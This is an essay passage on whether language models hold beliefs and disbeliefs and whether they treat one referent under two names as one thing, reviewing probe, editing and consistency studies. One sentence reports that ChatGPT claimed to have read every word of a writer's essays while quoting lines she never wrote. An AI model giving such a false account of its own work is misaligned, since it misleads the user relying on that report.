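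Other philosophers look for a position between two extremes. Williamson favours intensionalism, a very coarse view on which propositions true in exactly the same possible worlds are identical, so there is only one necessary truth. At the other extreme, theories that add *impossible* worlds, such as ones in which Orwell isn't Blair, can separate almost any two sentences. Jago argues in *A Granular Synthesis* that a "medium-grained" approach is worth taking seriously. Berto (2024), in *Hyperintensionality and overfitting*, develops a finer-grained view than intensionalism, on which a proposition consists of a set of possible worlds and a topic, which is what the proposition is about. This can separate the truth that five plus five is ten from the truth that Orwell is Orwell, because one is about numbers and the other is about a man. But if the topic is the man himself, however anyone thinks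 of him, "Orwell was born in India" and "Blair was born in India" still express one proposition, and the student still has two credences in it.

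## Do language models have beliefs and disbeliefs about things?

The student in Toronto clearly has beliefs, and philosophers disagree only about how to describe them. It is unclear whether a language model has beliefs at all. A coarse-grained account identifies a belief by an attitude, a thing and a property. It fits a language model only if the model has states that work like beliefs, those states are about things in the world, such as Orwell, and something in the model works like disbelief.

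### Looking inside a model

Bets can reveal a person's credences, but they don't work for models. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that we can offer a model a bet but can't pay it, and that it might not care about money anyway. The chatbots of 2024 also did little except produce text, so there was not much other behaviour to infer beliefs from, though a model that carries out long tasks provides more. But researchers can study a model in ways they can't study a person, by reading every number inside it, changing any of them and running it again from exactly the same starting point.

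A language model turns each word of its input into a long list of numbers. It revises these lists in a series of steps called layers, and at each layer it adds information from earlier words to each word's list. The model uses the last word's final list to calculate the probability of each possible next word. Researchers call the numbers at any layer "activations". A probe is a separate, much simpler program that receives some of these activations but not the words that produced them. Researchers train it on sentences they know to be true or false until it can use the activations to separate the true sentences from the false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to working out from a brain scan whether someone believes the claim they are considering.

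Some critics say a model can't have beliefs because it only predicts words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a model is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproducing, and people came to track the truth because it helped them reproduce. A model might likewise track the truth because this helps it predict text. The reply shows only that models could have beliefs, so we need a way to tell whether they do.

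### Four criteria for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria. The better a representation meets them, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about matters on which we would expect the model to be right.
- Coherence: the beliefs we read off it are roughly consistent, extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author", and don't change when we reword a sentence without changing its meaning.
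- Uniformity: we can read it in the same way whether the subject is cities, numbers or people.
- Use: the model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, to work out what to output.

The case for accuracy resembles Donald Davidson's principle of charity, which holds that we can't begin to interpret a stranger's language unless we assume the stranger is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. But researchers can test accuracy only on settled facts, and settled facts have a lot in common besides being true. Most are easy to check online, for example, and a probe might be detecting that rather than truth.

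In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that were very accurate at classifying sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" as true or false, but none of the sentences contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. Guessing would score about 50 per cent on an even mix of true and false sentences. The probes did this badly even after some training on other negated sentences, so they had detected something other than truth in those models.

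Researchers can test coherence without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model won't be confident both that it is even and that it is odd. But coherence alone is too weak a test, because what most Westerners believe is also fairly coherent, and a model might represent that instead.

A coarse-grained theorist should apply the requirement about rewording only to rewordings that keep the same name. On a coarse-grained account, "Orwell was born in India" and "Blair was born in India" have the same meaning, so a model that treats them differently is less coherent, which weakens the case that it has beliefs. But a childhood friend of Blair's who doesn't know that he is Orwell also treats them differently, and the friend obviously has beliefs.

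In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that true and false sentences about cities produced systematically different activations, but that the difference could follow one pattern for positive sentences and another for negated ones. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as weak evidence against uniformity and expect that better techniques will find patterns that hold more widely.

A belief differs from a signal that researchers can merely read because the person or model that has the belief uses it. Suppose someone's pupils widened whenever they heard something they thought was false. An observer could use this to tell what the person thought was false, but the person wouldn't check their own pupils to decide what to say. To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers change the signal and see how the model's output changes. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements were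 true while altering its activations, turning the supposed signal for truth into the signal for falsehood, or the reverse. If such changes systematically make the answers worse, the model was probably using the signal.

Herrmann and Levinstein also imagine a test closer to everyday belief. A model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. Researchers then reverse its representation of the sentence that umbrellas help keep people dry, and it recommends a newspaper instead. This would be better evidence of belief than a changed answer to a true-or-false question, because the representation would be guiding advice on another matter. But such tests are hard to design in general, because true beliefs are as useful to a liar as to an honest person, even though they say very different things.

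Even if a representation met all four criteria, we might learn only that the model marks whole sentences as true or false. A coarse-grained account also needs the thing and the property. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, describes an experiment that comes closer to providing them. Researchers trained a language model called Othello-GPT on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. By using probes on its activations, they could tell whether each square was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. The probes recovered a set of things, the squares, each paired with a property. The model hadn't just memorised games, because it played equally well when researchers left out of its training all the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. This is good evidence that a language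 model *can* represent things and their properties separately, though a game board is much simpler than the world that a chatbot's training text describes.

### Beliefs that explain behaviour

Some philosophers think we can tell whether a model has beliefs without looking inside it. According to interpretationism, something has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if we can explain its behaviour well by supposing that it is rational and has these states. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, take a good explanation to be one that is much simpler than its rivals and still predicts what would happen in many other circumstances. We explain why someone buys a coffee by saying that they want one, since an explanation in terms of their cells would be far more complicated and not much more accurate. We don't explain an apple's fall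 by saying that it wants to reach the ground, since an explanation in terms of gravity is just as simple and predicts more.

On this view, a model might have a clear internal signal for truth and still lack beliefs if its behaviour were too disorganised. Goldstein and Levinstein think this possibility is still open. They argue that language models have internal representations of the world, but on most theories belief also requires dispositions to act. Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together, because they take a system's beliefs to be whatever would have to be true for its actions to achieve its goals. On their account, a chatbot has beliefs only if its outputs are stable enough for us to explain them by saying that it pursues goals. Goldstein and Levinstein find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

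Herrmann and Levinstein also mention the philosopher Grace Helton's argument that anyone who has a belief must be able to change it in response to strong evidence against it. This could exclude models, whose internal settings usually stay fixed after training. But they note that a model can use new information within a conversation, which looks like at least a temporary change of belief.

An interpretationist can't describe a model's beliefs using coarse contents alone. If a model answers "yes" when asked whether Orwell was born in India and "no" when asked whether Blair was, the explanation that best predicts its answers has to include the names. The same is true of Blair's friend, so this isn't a special problem for models.

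### Inheriting a name

For a coarse-grained theorist, a model has beliefs about Orwell only if its states are about the man himself, however skilfully it uses his name. Neither a model trained only on text nor the student in Toronto has ever encountered him. On Kripke's account of names, parents name a child, the name passes from speaker to speaker, and later speakers can use it to talk about that person while knowing almost nothing about them.

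In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch applies this account to language models. Koch imagines Martha, who has been cut off from the news for years and first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist. He tells her that Obama wasn't born in the United States. This is false, and it is all she has heard about Obama, but if she asks whether he is still alive, she is asking about Obama. The people who wrote a model's training text belong to the same chain, so the model's use of the name may still refer to Obama, even if its information about him is wrong.

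Kripke thought people who pick up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Someone who likes the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. Koch assumes, for the sake of argument, that models have no mental states, and so no intentions. This would prevent them from inheriting a name's reference if Kripke's condition required a positive intention to keep the reference the same. But perhaps the condition excludes only speakers who intend to use the name for something else, like the aardvark's owner. A model with no intentions would meet this weaker condition automatically. So would a random letter generator, so the weaker condition is plausible only if the model's use of the name also comes from earlier uses in the right way. Koch thinks that training on human text provides this connection.

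Lederman and Mahowald try to say what the right connection is. If the wind blows a page of a biography into a malfunctioning photocopier, the name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet. A program that copied single words at random from human text would also produce names that refer. But if it happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", Lederman and Mahowald think this wouldn't be a meaningful sentence, because only chance put the words together. A language model is different, because it produces intelligible text when trained on intelligible text and would presumably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. Its new sentences can therefore get their meaning from the people who wrote the training text, even if the model has no beliefs.

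### A new name for Robespierre

Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for this explanation. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and state true facts about them under that name. The model described "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald take the name to refer to Robespierre. If nobody had called him that before, as seems likely, the name can't have inherited this reference from the training text. They also describe a task in which a model draws a picture out of typed characters and names its parts, so that the things named are new too. They expected models to be able to do this but left it to others to test how reliably they do.

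Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the name could get its reference from the people who rate a model's answers during training, the model's creators, the user who writes the prompt or the reader of the output. The user seems the best candidate, having asked for a new name for a real person. But they judge that "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre if a program producing random prompts happened to produce this one, with no user intending anything. They think the simplest explanation is that the model intends the name to stand for him. For anyone with some confidence in interpretationism, this is evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

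The argument depends heavily on the judgment about the random prompt, and people who think meaning requires intentions may not share that judgment. In the real case, the user's intentions seem enough to explain the reference. So the example gives at most modest support to the claim that GPT-4 had intentions of its own.

### Meaning without intentions

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny that the outputs refer to anything. They argue that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that models don't have them. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and thinks she is talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that what she said was false,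 because she meant the animal. They also think that only the speaker's intentions can settle what the pronouns refer to in "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", where it is unclear who was wearing the glasses and whose they were.

They then extend the argument to all words. The same string of sounds or marks could belong to any number of possible languages. Even in real ones, "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English but not in Canadian English. They argue that the speaker's intention determines which conventions apply, so if a model has no such intentions, nothing determines what its words mean.

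In June 2026, Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, presented the dispute as a choice between three claims that can't all be true:

1. What chatbots output is meaningful.
2. It is meaningful only if chatbots have communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots don't have communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject the third, because they regard ChatGPT as an agent with knowledge, beliefs and desires. Stone and Stojnić reject the second, because people often produce meaningful words that they didn't intend. Someone who means to say "tennis racket" but says "tennis bat" has still used the word "bat". A doctor may accidentally send a nurse a message meant for a child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm." The doctor didn't mean to tell the nurse anything, but the nurse is right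 to think the message has a meaning.

In their view, which word someone has used depends on the process that selected it and on the history connecting it to earlier uses. They think similar processes occur in language models. During training, a model develops different activations for "racket" in sentences about tennis than in sentences about noise. A difference of this kind could determine which sort of bat a model's sentence is about. It is less clear what would determine whose glasses Sita saw, but a sentence can be meaningful even if nothing determines who one of its pronouns refers to.

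Stone and Stojnić add that we need to treat chatbots' words as meaningful in order to criticise them, because we can call a claim false only if it means something. In 2025, for example, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to assess her essays. It claimed to have read every word, but it quoted lines she hadn't written.

Stone and Stojnić have the stronger argument. The slips show that a word can have its ordinary meaning even when the speaker doesn't intend that meaning. The general argument about possible languages shows at most that *somebody's* intentions had to establish the conventions of English, and the people who wrote the training text had such intentions.

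But a model can produce meaningful sentences about Orwell without having beliefs about him. Goldstein and Levinstein compare such a model to a person who pronounces French sentences without knowing any French. Whether the sentences mean anything when that person says them doesn't tell us what the person believes. For a model to have beliefs about Orwell, its internal states have to be about him.

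Goldstein and Levinstein think that such states can be about things the model has only processed text about. Cats indirectly affect a model's activations for "cat", because they caused people to write about cats, and this text shaped the activations. Representation may not require such a causal chain. A drop in air pressure causes both a low barometer reading and a storm, so the reading represents the coming storm although neither causes the other. Models that process images also have a more direct connection to what they represent.

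A well-known objection comes from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's story about a very intelligent octopus that eavesdrops on telegraph messages between two islands. The octopus learns to imitate the islanders, but when one of them invents a catapult, it can't know what the islanders are talking about. Goldstein and Levinstein are unsure whether the octopus could represent the catapult, but they reply that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see.

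If these replies succeed, a model's belief-like states can be about the same people as its training text. Its states for "Orwell" and "Blair" would then be about one man even if nothing in the model connected them, which is what a coarse-grained theorist says about Blair's friend.

### Where disbelief would show

Smart argues that rejecting a proposition is different from believing its negation. A probe for truth usually produces a score on a scale from false to true, and a low score, though naturally called disbelief, doesn't distinguish between the two. Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence criterion makes them even harder to distinguish. If a model strongly believes that Paris is in France, they want to be able to infer that it strongly disbelieves that Paris is not in France. In a fully coherent representation, a low score for a proposition therefore always goes with a high score for its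 negation. Smart's Riley rejected the '65 Corvette without forming the belief that the red car was not the '65, and a model in the same condition would look incoherent by this criterion.

A score in the middle of the scale is also ambiguous. It may indicate uncertainty, as with the number of stars, or that the sentence is neither true nor false, which is what Smart's Hank thinks about the claim that Brita was brave. To tell these apart, researchers would need a probe that sorts sentences into true, false and neither, and a way to check that the probe isn't just detecting the word "not".

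*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, August 2026) used a related set of labels to test Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, on 85 statements in 17 families. Each family had an original statement, three rewordings and a similar statement that made sense. In one family, the original statement described a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle, and the sensible counterpart was "A square is drawn inside a circle." The model had to label each statement coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined (raising a real question without contradicting itself).

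It chose the right label for 47 of the 85 statements (55.3 per cent). It labelled 58 as paradoxes, including 31 of the 32 real paradoxes, 12 of the 24 contradictions and 8 of the 17 statements that made sense. So it was better at detecting that a statement was odd than at identifying what was odd about it.

Lee also trained probes to tell coherent statements from the rest, using activations recorded just before the model answered, and tested each probe on families it hadn't seen. The probes scored 0.50 at the input, no better than guessing, and the score rose to 0.79 at layer 18 of 34. Programs that used only the words or letters of the statements scored at most 0.52, and one that used only their length scored 0.54. The activations therefore contain information about coherence that isn't obvious from the wording. Another probe predicted whether the model itself would call a statement coherent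 and scored 0.92 at layer 17, but this result is less reliable because the model gave that answer only 12 times.

As Lee says, a probe can read information the model doesn't use. Lee didn't alter the activations to see whether the answers changed, so the study doesn't address Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use. The coherent statements were also all written as counterparts to the others, so the probes may have detected a difference other than coherence between the two groups.

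The study provides even less evidence about disbelief. Lee tested sentences that are hard to interpret coherently, not ordinary falsehoods. "Orwell was born in Kent" is false but makes sense, so someone can disbelieve it without finding it odd. A signal that a sentence is odd is therefore not a rejection of what it says about a thing.

### "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is"

This sentence could easily be true, since it often rains without the speaker knowing, but asserting it would be absurd. The philosopher G. E. Moore, who discovered the paradox, explained that people who assert something imply that they believe it. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether language models recognise the absurdity. The study used sentences of the form *p* ∧ ¬B(*p*), where B(*p*) means that the speaker believes *p*. It set aside the form *p* ∧ B(¬*p*), as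 in "It is raining, but I believe that it isn't." It therefore concerns speakers who lack the belief that *p*, whether or not they also disbelieve *p*.

One study tested eleven models that anyone can download, the largest with 36 billion parameters, along with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. It took 200 statements such as "The side gate is closed" and added one of three endings: "but I don't believe that", "but that's okay" or "but it isn't". The models had to say whether it made sense for a speaker called Robin to say the resulting sentence. Overall, they accepted the harmless "but that's okay" most often, the contradictory "but it isn't" least often, and Moore's sentence, which ends "but I don't believe that", somewhere in between, as people do. Haiku did not follow this pattern when it reasoned before answering.

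The models weren't simply reacting to a familiar string of words. Rewording Moore's sentence did not raise any model family's overall rate of acceptance. In another test, Robin reads the first half aloud from a worksheet and then adds a comment, so she isn't asserting that the gate is closed. The table shows how much more often the models then accepted what she said:

| What Robin says | Change without reasoning (percentage points) | Change with reasoning (percentage points) |
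|---|---|---|
| "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" | +40 | +53 |
| "The side gate is closed, but that's okay" | +15 | +6 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | +10 | −4 |

The third sentence, "It's my turn", is a check, because it isn't on the worksheet and so Robin is still asserting it. Reading aloud made a large difference only to the sentence that Robin could be reading out rather than asserting.

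Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the models reach these judgments by thinking about what Robin believes. For 12 situations, they asked each model how likely Robin was to say various things. Separately, they gave the models her words and asked which situation she might be in. The answers often didn't match. Given Moore's sentence, models that reasoned first accepted that Robin might be in 27 to 58 per cent of the situations where, by their own ratings, she wouldn't have said it, depending on the model family. When no context was given, 70 per cent of the reasoning chains rejected the sentence by citing the paradox or the rule about assertion. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, though they warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and that larger models may differ.

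The ratings also show that models can distinguish having no belief about a statement from believing its negation. When Robin had no evidence and no view, Qwen3.5-4B, one of the smallest models, gave 89 per cent of its rating to the answer that she didn't know. When she had checked and believed that the statement was false, it gave 92 per cent to the negation. But these are beliefs that the model ascribes to Robin. It might track them without having beliefs of its own, much as a novelist who believes in God can portray an atheist convincingly.

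Neither study is evidence that disbelief is a separate state in models. Lee found a signal for incoherence, and Zheng and colleagues found that models can distinguish ignorance from belief in a negation. To find disbelief as Smart understands it, researchers would need to find a signal that appears when a model rejects an ordinary falsehood, such as that Orwell was born in Kent. They would then have to remove that signal and check that the model stopped ruling out Kent but still represented the negation, that Orwell was not born in Kent, in the same way.

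## Do language models treat one thing under two names as one thing?

Researchers can test whether anything in a model connects names such as "Orwell" and "Blair" by asking it thousands of questions twice, changing only the name. They can also compare the model's activations for the two names.

### Right under one name, wrong under another

The David Guetta example comes from a study that Nishida and colleagues published in April 2026. They took the names from Wikipedia, which redirects anyone who looks up "NYT" to the article "The New York Times". They collected 14,672 facts, such as people's occupations and places of birth, and asked about each one using the article's title and then at least one other name. They put the resulting 15,888 pairs of questions to 13 models. Twelve can be downloaded by anyone and have between about 400 million and 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during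 training). The other was OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

Small spelling changes made the least difference. Pythia-12B, a model from 2023, gave Cape Town as the birthplace of both "J. M. Coetzee" and "J M Coetzee". Alternative names and abbreviations made the most difference, and initials such as "NYT" were especially hard. Longer versions of a name caused less trouble, perhaps because they contain clues to the answer. Mistakes, such as "Christian Ronaldo" for Cristiano Ronaldo, fell in between. *When the Text Is Silent* (November 2026) reports that three newer models reliably matched slightly misspelt names of public figures to the person intended.

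Larger models tended to be more consistent, with exceptions, and even GPT-4o mini changed some of its answers when the name changed. The Wikipedia article's title wasn't always the best name to use. Pythia-12B answered baseball when asked which sport José García Castro played, but it correctly answered soccer when the question called him Pepillo II.

Nishida and colleagues call a pair of answers consistent if both are right or both are wrong. A model that says someone was born in Leeds under one name and in Cardiff under another therefore counts as consistent if the person was born in Hull. A preliminary test on Pythia-12B, with 14,489 pairs from an older set of questions, shows how much this could hide:

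| | Right under the article's title | Wrong under the article's title |
|---|---|---|
| Right under the other name | 4,285 | 608 |
| Wrong under the other name | 2,821 | 6,775 |

The model was right under only one of the names in 23.7 per cent of pairs. It was wrong under both in 47 per cent, and the table doesn't show how many of those pairs contain conflicting answers. A right answer and a wrong one don't always conflict either, since someone could be both a DJ and an actor. The measure shows how often changing the name changes whether the answer is right, which is only loosely related to how often a model contradicts itself. When Pythia-12B was right under the title, it was wrong under the other name about 40 per cent of the time.

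Despite these results, text about "Blair" may help a model answer questions about "Orwell". If models learned about each name separately, their accuracy under a name should depend on how often that name appears in their training text, and not on how often the same thing appears under other names. Nishida and colleagues checked this for models whose training text is public. For Pythia-12B, accuracy had a correlation of 0.142 with how often the thing appeared under any name, holding the frequency of the particular name fixed, and 0.074 with the particular name's frequency, holding the thing's fixed. For questions that used the article's title, the figures were 0.148 and −0.009. This is what we would expect if models applied what they learned under one name to another, but the correlations are weak, and much-discussed things might be easier to learn about for other reasons.

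Chemistry is a more extreme case. A chemist can refer to aspirin by its common name, by its systematic name, 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid, or by a SMILES string, a line of letters and symbols that spells out its structure. *Same Molecule, Different Knowledge* (Saadi and Wang, 2026) tested seven models on 896 drugs under all three. ChemDFM-v2.0-14B, a model specialised in chemistry, correctly said what a drug treats 38.8 per cent of the time when given its common name and 2.1 per cent of the time when given its SMILES string. It did better with the string when asked whether the molecule contained a benzene ring, scoring 94.6 per cent against 76.7 per cent with the common name. All seven models did better with the common name on the first question and with the string on the second.

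A SMILES string is more like a description than a name, because a model can read a benzene ring off the string itself. Unsurprisingly, this makes some questions easier. The poor results on what drugs treat are more troubling, because the models often gave this information when they saw the common name.

### Do activations group mentions of the same thing?

In *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (June 2025), Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues looked for connections between names inside five models, the newest of which was Llama 3 8B. They used passages labelled with the person, place or organisation each name refers to. If a model tracks things as well as names, "Obama" and "Barack Obama" should produce similar activations when both refer to the former president, and "Obama" should produce different activations when it refers to Michelle Obama.

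Their method had three main steps:

1. They gave the model each passage twice in a row and recorded its activations at the second appearance of the name. A model can't read ahead, so at the first appearance it would have lacked any information that came later in the passage.
2. They reduced each set of activations, which can contain thousands of numbers, to 20 numbers.
3. They found the centre of each thing's mentions and checked which mentions lay close to it. The score is 1 if these are all the mentions of that thing and no others.

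The models' overall scores were between about 0.8 and 0.9 when one name could refer to several things, and between 0.66 and 0.8 when one thing had several names. The models used the rest of the passage as well as the words themselves to make these groupings. In Llama 2 7B, the score for things with several names rose from 0.3 at the input to 0.81 eight layers later, after the model had added information from the passage. It did worst, with a score of about 0.5, on things whose names look nothing alike, such as the basketball team called both "Saski Baskonia" and "Taugrés".

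This is good evidence that activations contain information about which thing a name refers to. But the method for choosing the 20 numbers uses the correct labels, so, like a probe, it can find information that the model doesn't use. Sakata and colleagues found that models predicted words better when they separated things more clearly, which is some evidence of use. The passages could also explain part of the result. Articles about one basketball team have a lot in common, so a model might group the team's mentions without having linked its two names.

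Saadi and Wang had no such passages for their molecules. For each drug's common name, they found which of the 896 SMILES strings had the most similar activations. Even at the best layer, this was the right string for only 0.7 to 2.8 per cent of the drugs, depending on the model. Chance would give 0.11 per cent, so the models connected names to strings, but only very weakly.

### Two things under one name

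A model can also treat two things that share a name as one thing. In *To Know or Not To Know?*, Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) tested six models, now long out of date, on 49 names that a company shares with something else, such as Apple (also a fruit), Amazon (also a figure from myth) and Boeing (also a man). The models could describe both things when told which one to describe. But when asked for a founding year, a date of birth or a fruit's colour, they interpreted the name correctly only 80.0 per cent of the time. This rose to 90.5 per cent when the question used "company Apple" or "person Boeing".

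Not all of these errors are false merges. Mixtral, one of the models, refused to give a date of birth for "a person Boeing" on the grounds that Boeing is a corporation. It picked the company instead of the person, but it didn't confuse the two. Some models gave the year a company was founded as a date of birth, which looks much more like a merge because it attributes a fact about the company to the person.

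When a system mistakes two things for one, it can find contradictions that aren't there. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, built a system that searches Wikipedia for statements that contradict each other, and compared it with two simpler ones, running all three with models such as GPT-4o. Given one statement that conflicts with another part of Wikipedia and one that doesn't, the best system ranked the conflicting one as more suspicious 75.1 per cent of the time. All the systems frequently confused people or things with the same name and so reported false contradictions, though Semnani and colleagues don't count these errors. Systems could also mistake one thing for two, as when they reported a discrepancy between "DoriMusu 1" and "Dreams 1", the Japanese and English titles of one album.

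Semnani and colleagues estimate that at least 3.3 per cent of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict something else in it. Models learn from Wikipedia, so a model that gives conflicting answers about one thing under two names may just be repeating two articles that disagree.

Saadi and Wang tried to make models mistake two drugs for one by giving them the SMILES string of one drug with the name of another. When asked to identify the molecule, ChemDFM-v2.0-14B gave the named drug 85.5 per cent of the time. When asked about benzene rings, it gave the correct answer for the drug in the string 95.3 per cent of the time. It was combining facts about two molecules as if they belonged to one. The prompt had presented them as one, which may excuse this. But when Saadi and Wang asked directly whether a name and a string went together, the models rejected only 17.5 to 43.1 per cent of wrong names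 that belonged to structurally similar molecules.

### Teaching a fact under one name

Researchers can also test whether a trained model treats two names as names for one thing by editing a single fact in the model and then asking about it under the other name. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) uses the musician Prince as an example. After researchers change who the model names as Prince's sibling, the model should give the new answer when asked for the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson. *UniEdit* (2025) includes a test of this kind and a separate test of whether the edited model can tell that two descriptions pick out the same thing. *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing* (2025) adds a test across languages. One of its examples restates a Chinese sentence about a company's total assets with the words "Total Assets" in English. This changes the name of the property and not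 of the company, but a coarse-grained theorist should care about both, because the content is the pair of company and property.

Saadi and Wang ran the test on drugs. They taught a model a false use for a drug under its common name, then asked what the drug treats, identifying it by its SMILES string. For each of four models, they tried both ROME, which rewrites a specific association in the model, and ordinary further training. Either method can also make a model give the new answer for unrelated drugs, so Saadi and Wang subtracted the rate at which this happened.

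With ROME, ChemDFM-v2.0-14B gave the new answer 52.2 per cent of the time under the common name and 22.1 per cent under the SMILES string. It also gave the new answer for unrelated drugs 19.8 per cent of the time. Subtracting that rate from the SMILES result leaves 2.3 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Only two of the eight combinations of model and method showed reliable transfer, and the larger effect was 13.0 points, for Llama 3.1 8B with ROME.

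This was a hard test, because even before the edit the models could rarely identify what a drug treats from its SMILES string. An edit made under "Prince" might well carry over better to "Prince Roger Nelson". Still, the result fits Heck's account of Fred better than the idea that there is only one belief per content. If a model has two states with the content ⟨aspirin, treating pain⟩, one reached through the name and one through the string, an edit can change the first without changing the second.

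In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that a model trained on a sentence such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" often can't answer when asked who directed *A Journey Through Time*. They called this the reversal curse. The model can get from the invented director's name to her description, but often not from the description to her name. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a fair test has to ask for something that follows from the original fact, and that swapping the two halves of a sentence doesn't guarantee this.

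Language models can still show the reversal curse, but researchers now know more about how to prevent it. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that models trained in the ordinary way, to predict the next word, still scored near 0 per cent on reversed questions, even though the training included many other facts in both directions. When training sometimes hid the first name in a sentence and made the model fill it in, accuracy on invented celebrities reached 45.0 per cent for Gemma 3 4B and 86.4 per cent for BERT-Large, an older kind of model that reads text in both directions. If training never made the model predict the first name, accuracy was again 0 per cent. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proposes a different remedy for models that predict the next word.

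But a model that answers in both directions may not have a single representation of the fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the activations for a fact with those for its reversal and found them far apart. In Gemma, a simple classifier given the change in activations from one fact to another couldn't tell whether the second was the first reversed or an unrelated fact. The model seemed to have stored the fact twice, once for each direction. They acknowledge that their test could have missed a more complicated connection.

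### Three causes of conflicting answers

Suppose that a model says that Blair was born in India and that Orwell was born in Kent. This could happen for three different reasons:

- **It lacks the identity.** The model hasn't learned that Orwell is Blair.
- **It doesn't use the identity.** The model has learned that Orwell is Blair, and says so when asked, but doesn't draw on this when answering a question about Orwell.
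- **Its answers vary anyway.** The model might have changed its answer on a second try, or after a small change of wording, even if the name had stayed the same.

Only a model that lacks the identity is in the position of Blair's childhood friend. One that doesn't use the identity is more like the person who can't think of "dreamt" until someone mentions it, the kind of case that theories of fragmentation explain best. One whose answers vary anyway has a problem that has nothing to do with names. Three simple tests can help to tell these apart, though each has a weakness:

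| Test | If it lacks the identity | If it doesn't use the identity | If its answers vary anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat and reword the question, keeping the name | Answers stay the same | Answers stay the same | Answers change |
| Ask whether Orwell is Blair | It says no or guesses | It says yes | It may say either |
| Mention in the question that Orwell is Blair | Conflict disappears | Conflict disappears | Conflict may remain |

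Nishida and colleagues gave Pythia-12B a version of the second test, with questions such as "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" The model answered yes for only 33.4 per cent of the true identities and no for 71.1 per cent of the false ones. Its average accuracy was 52.2 per cent, and guessing would give 50. The model evidently hadn't learned many of the identities, or at least couldn't report them. But this doesn't fully explain its answers, because it recognised initials and longer names about equally often, while initials disrupted its answers far more.

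Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, had GPT-3.5 itself paraphrase or translate questions and then answer both versions. If it can translate a question properly, it presumably knows that the two versions ask the same thing. They also compared its answers with each other instead of with the truth, which avoids the problem with Nishida and colleagues' measure. A model that says in both English and German that the capital of Morocco is Marrakesh is wrong but consistent. GPT-3.5 often gave inconsistent answers, even about simple facts. Inconsistent answers therefore have causes other than not knowing that two expressions mean the same thing, though these tests varied whole questions and not just names.

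Comparisons between languages also need to check the grammar of the questions, since a model may do worse on questions about a city under its Czech name only because the Czech is bad. Semenov and Sennrich (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, showed that one widely used set of questions contains many ungrammatical translations, because its makers translated names and sentence templates separately. When they used Google Translate on whole sentences instead, Llama 2 7B ranked the right answer first for 67.0 per cent of the Czech facts, up from 57.9. The Croatian result hardly changed.

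The best evidence that a model can link two names for one thing and still not use the link comes from Saadi and Wang. They picked out the drugs whose common name a model could produce from the SMILES string alone. Of the 62 such drugs for ChemDFM-v2.0-14B, the model could say what 25 treat when given the name, but only 2 when given the string. So for at least 23 drugs, it could get from the string to the name and from the name to the fact, but not from the string to the fact. A second chemistry model had a similar gap, with 14 of 72 drugs correct from the name and 6 from the string. The evidence comes mostly from chemistry models, because the general-purpose models could name at most 7 drugs from their strings. Many more drugs passed an easier test, in which a model had to choose the right name over a wrong one three times, but a model that guessed would pass one time in eight.

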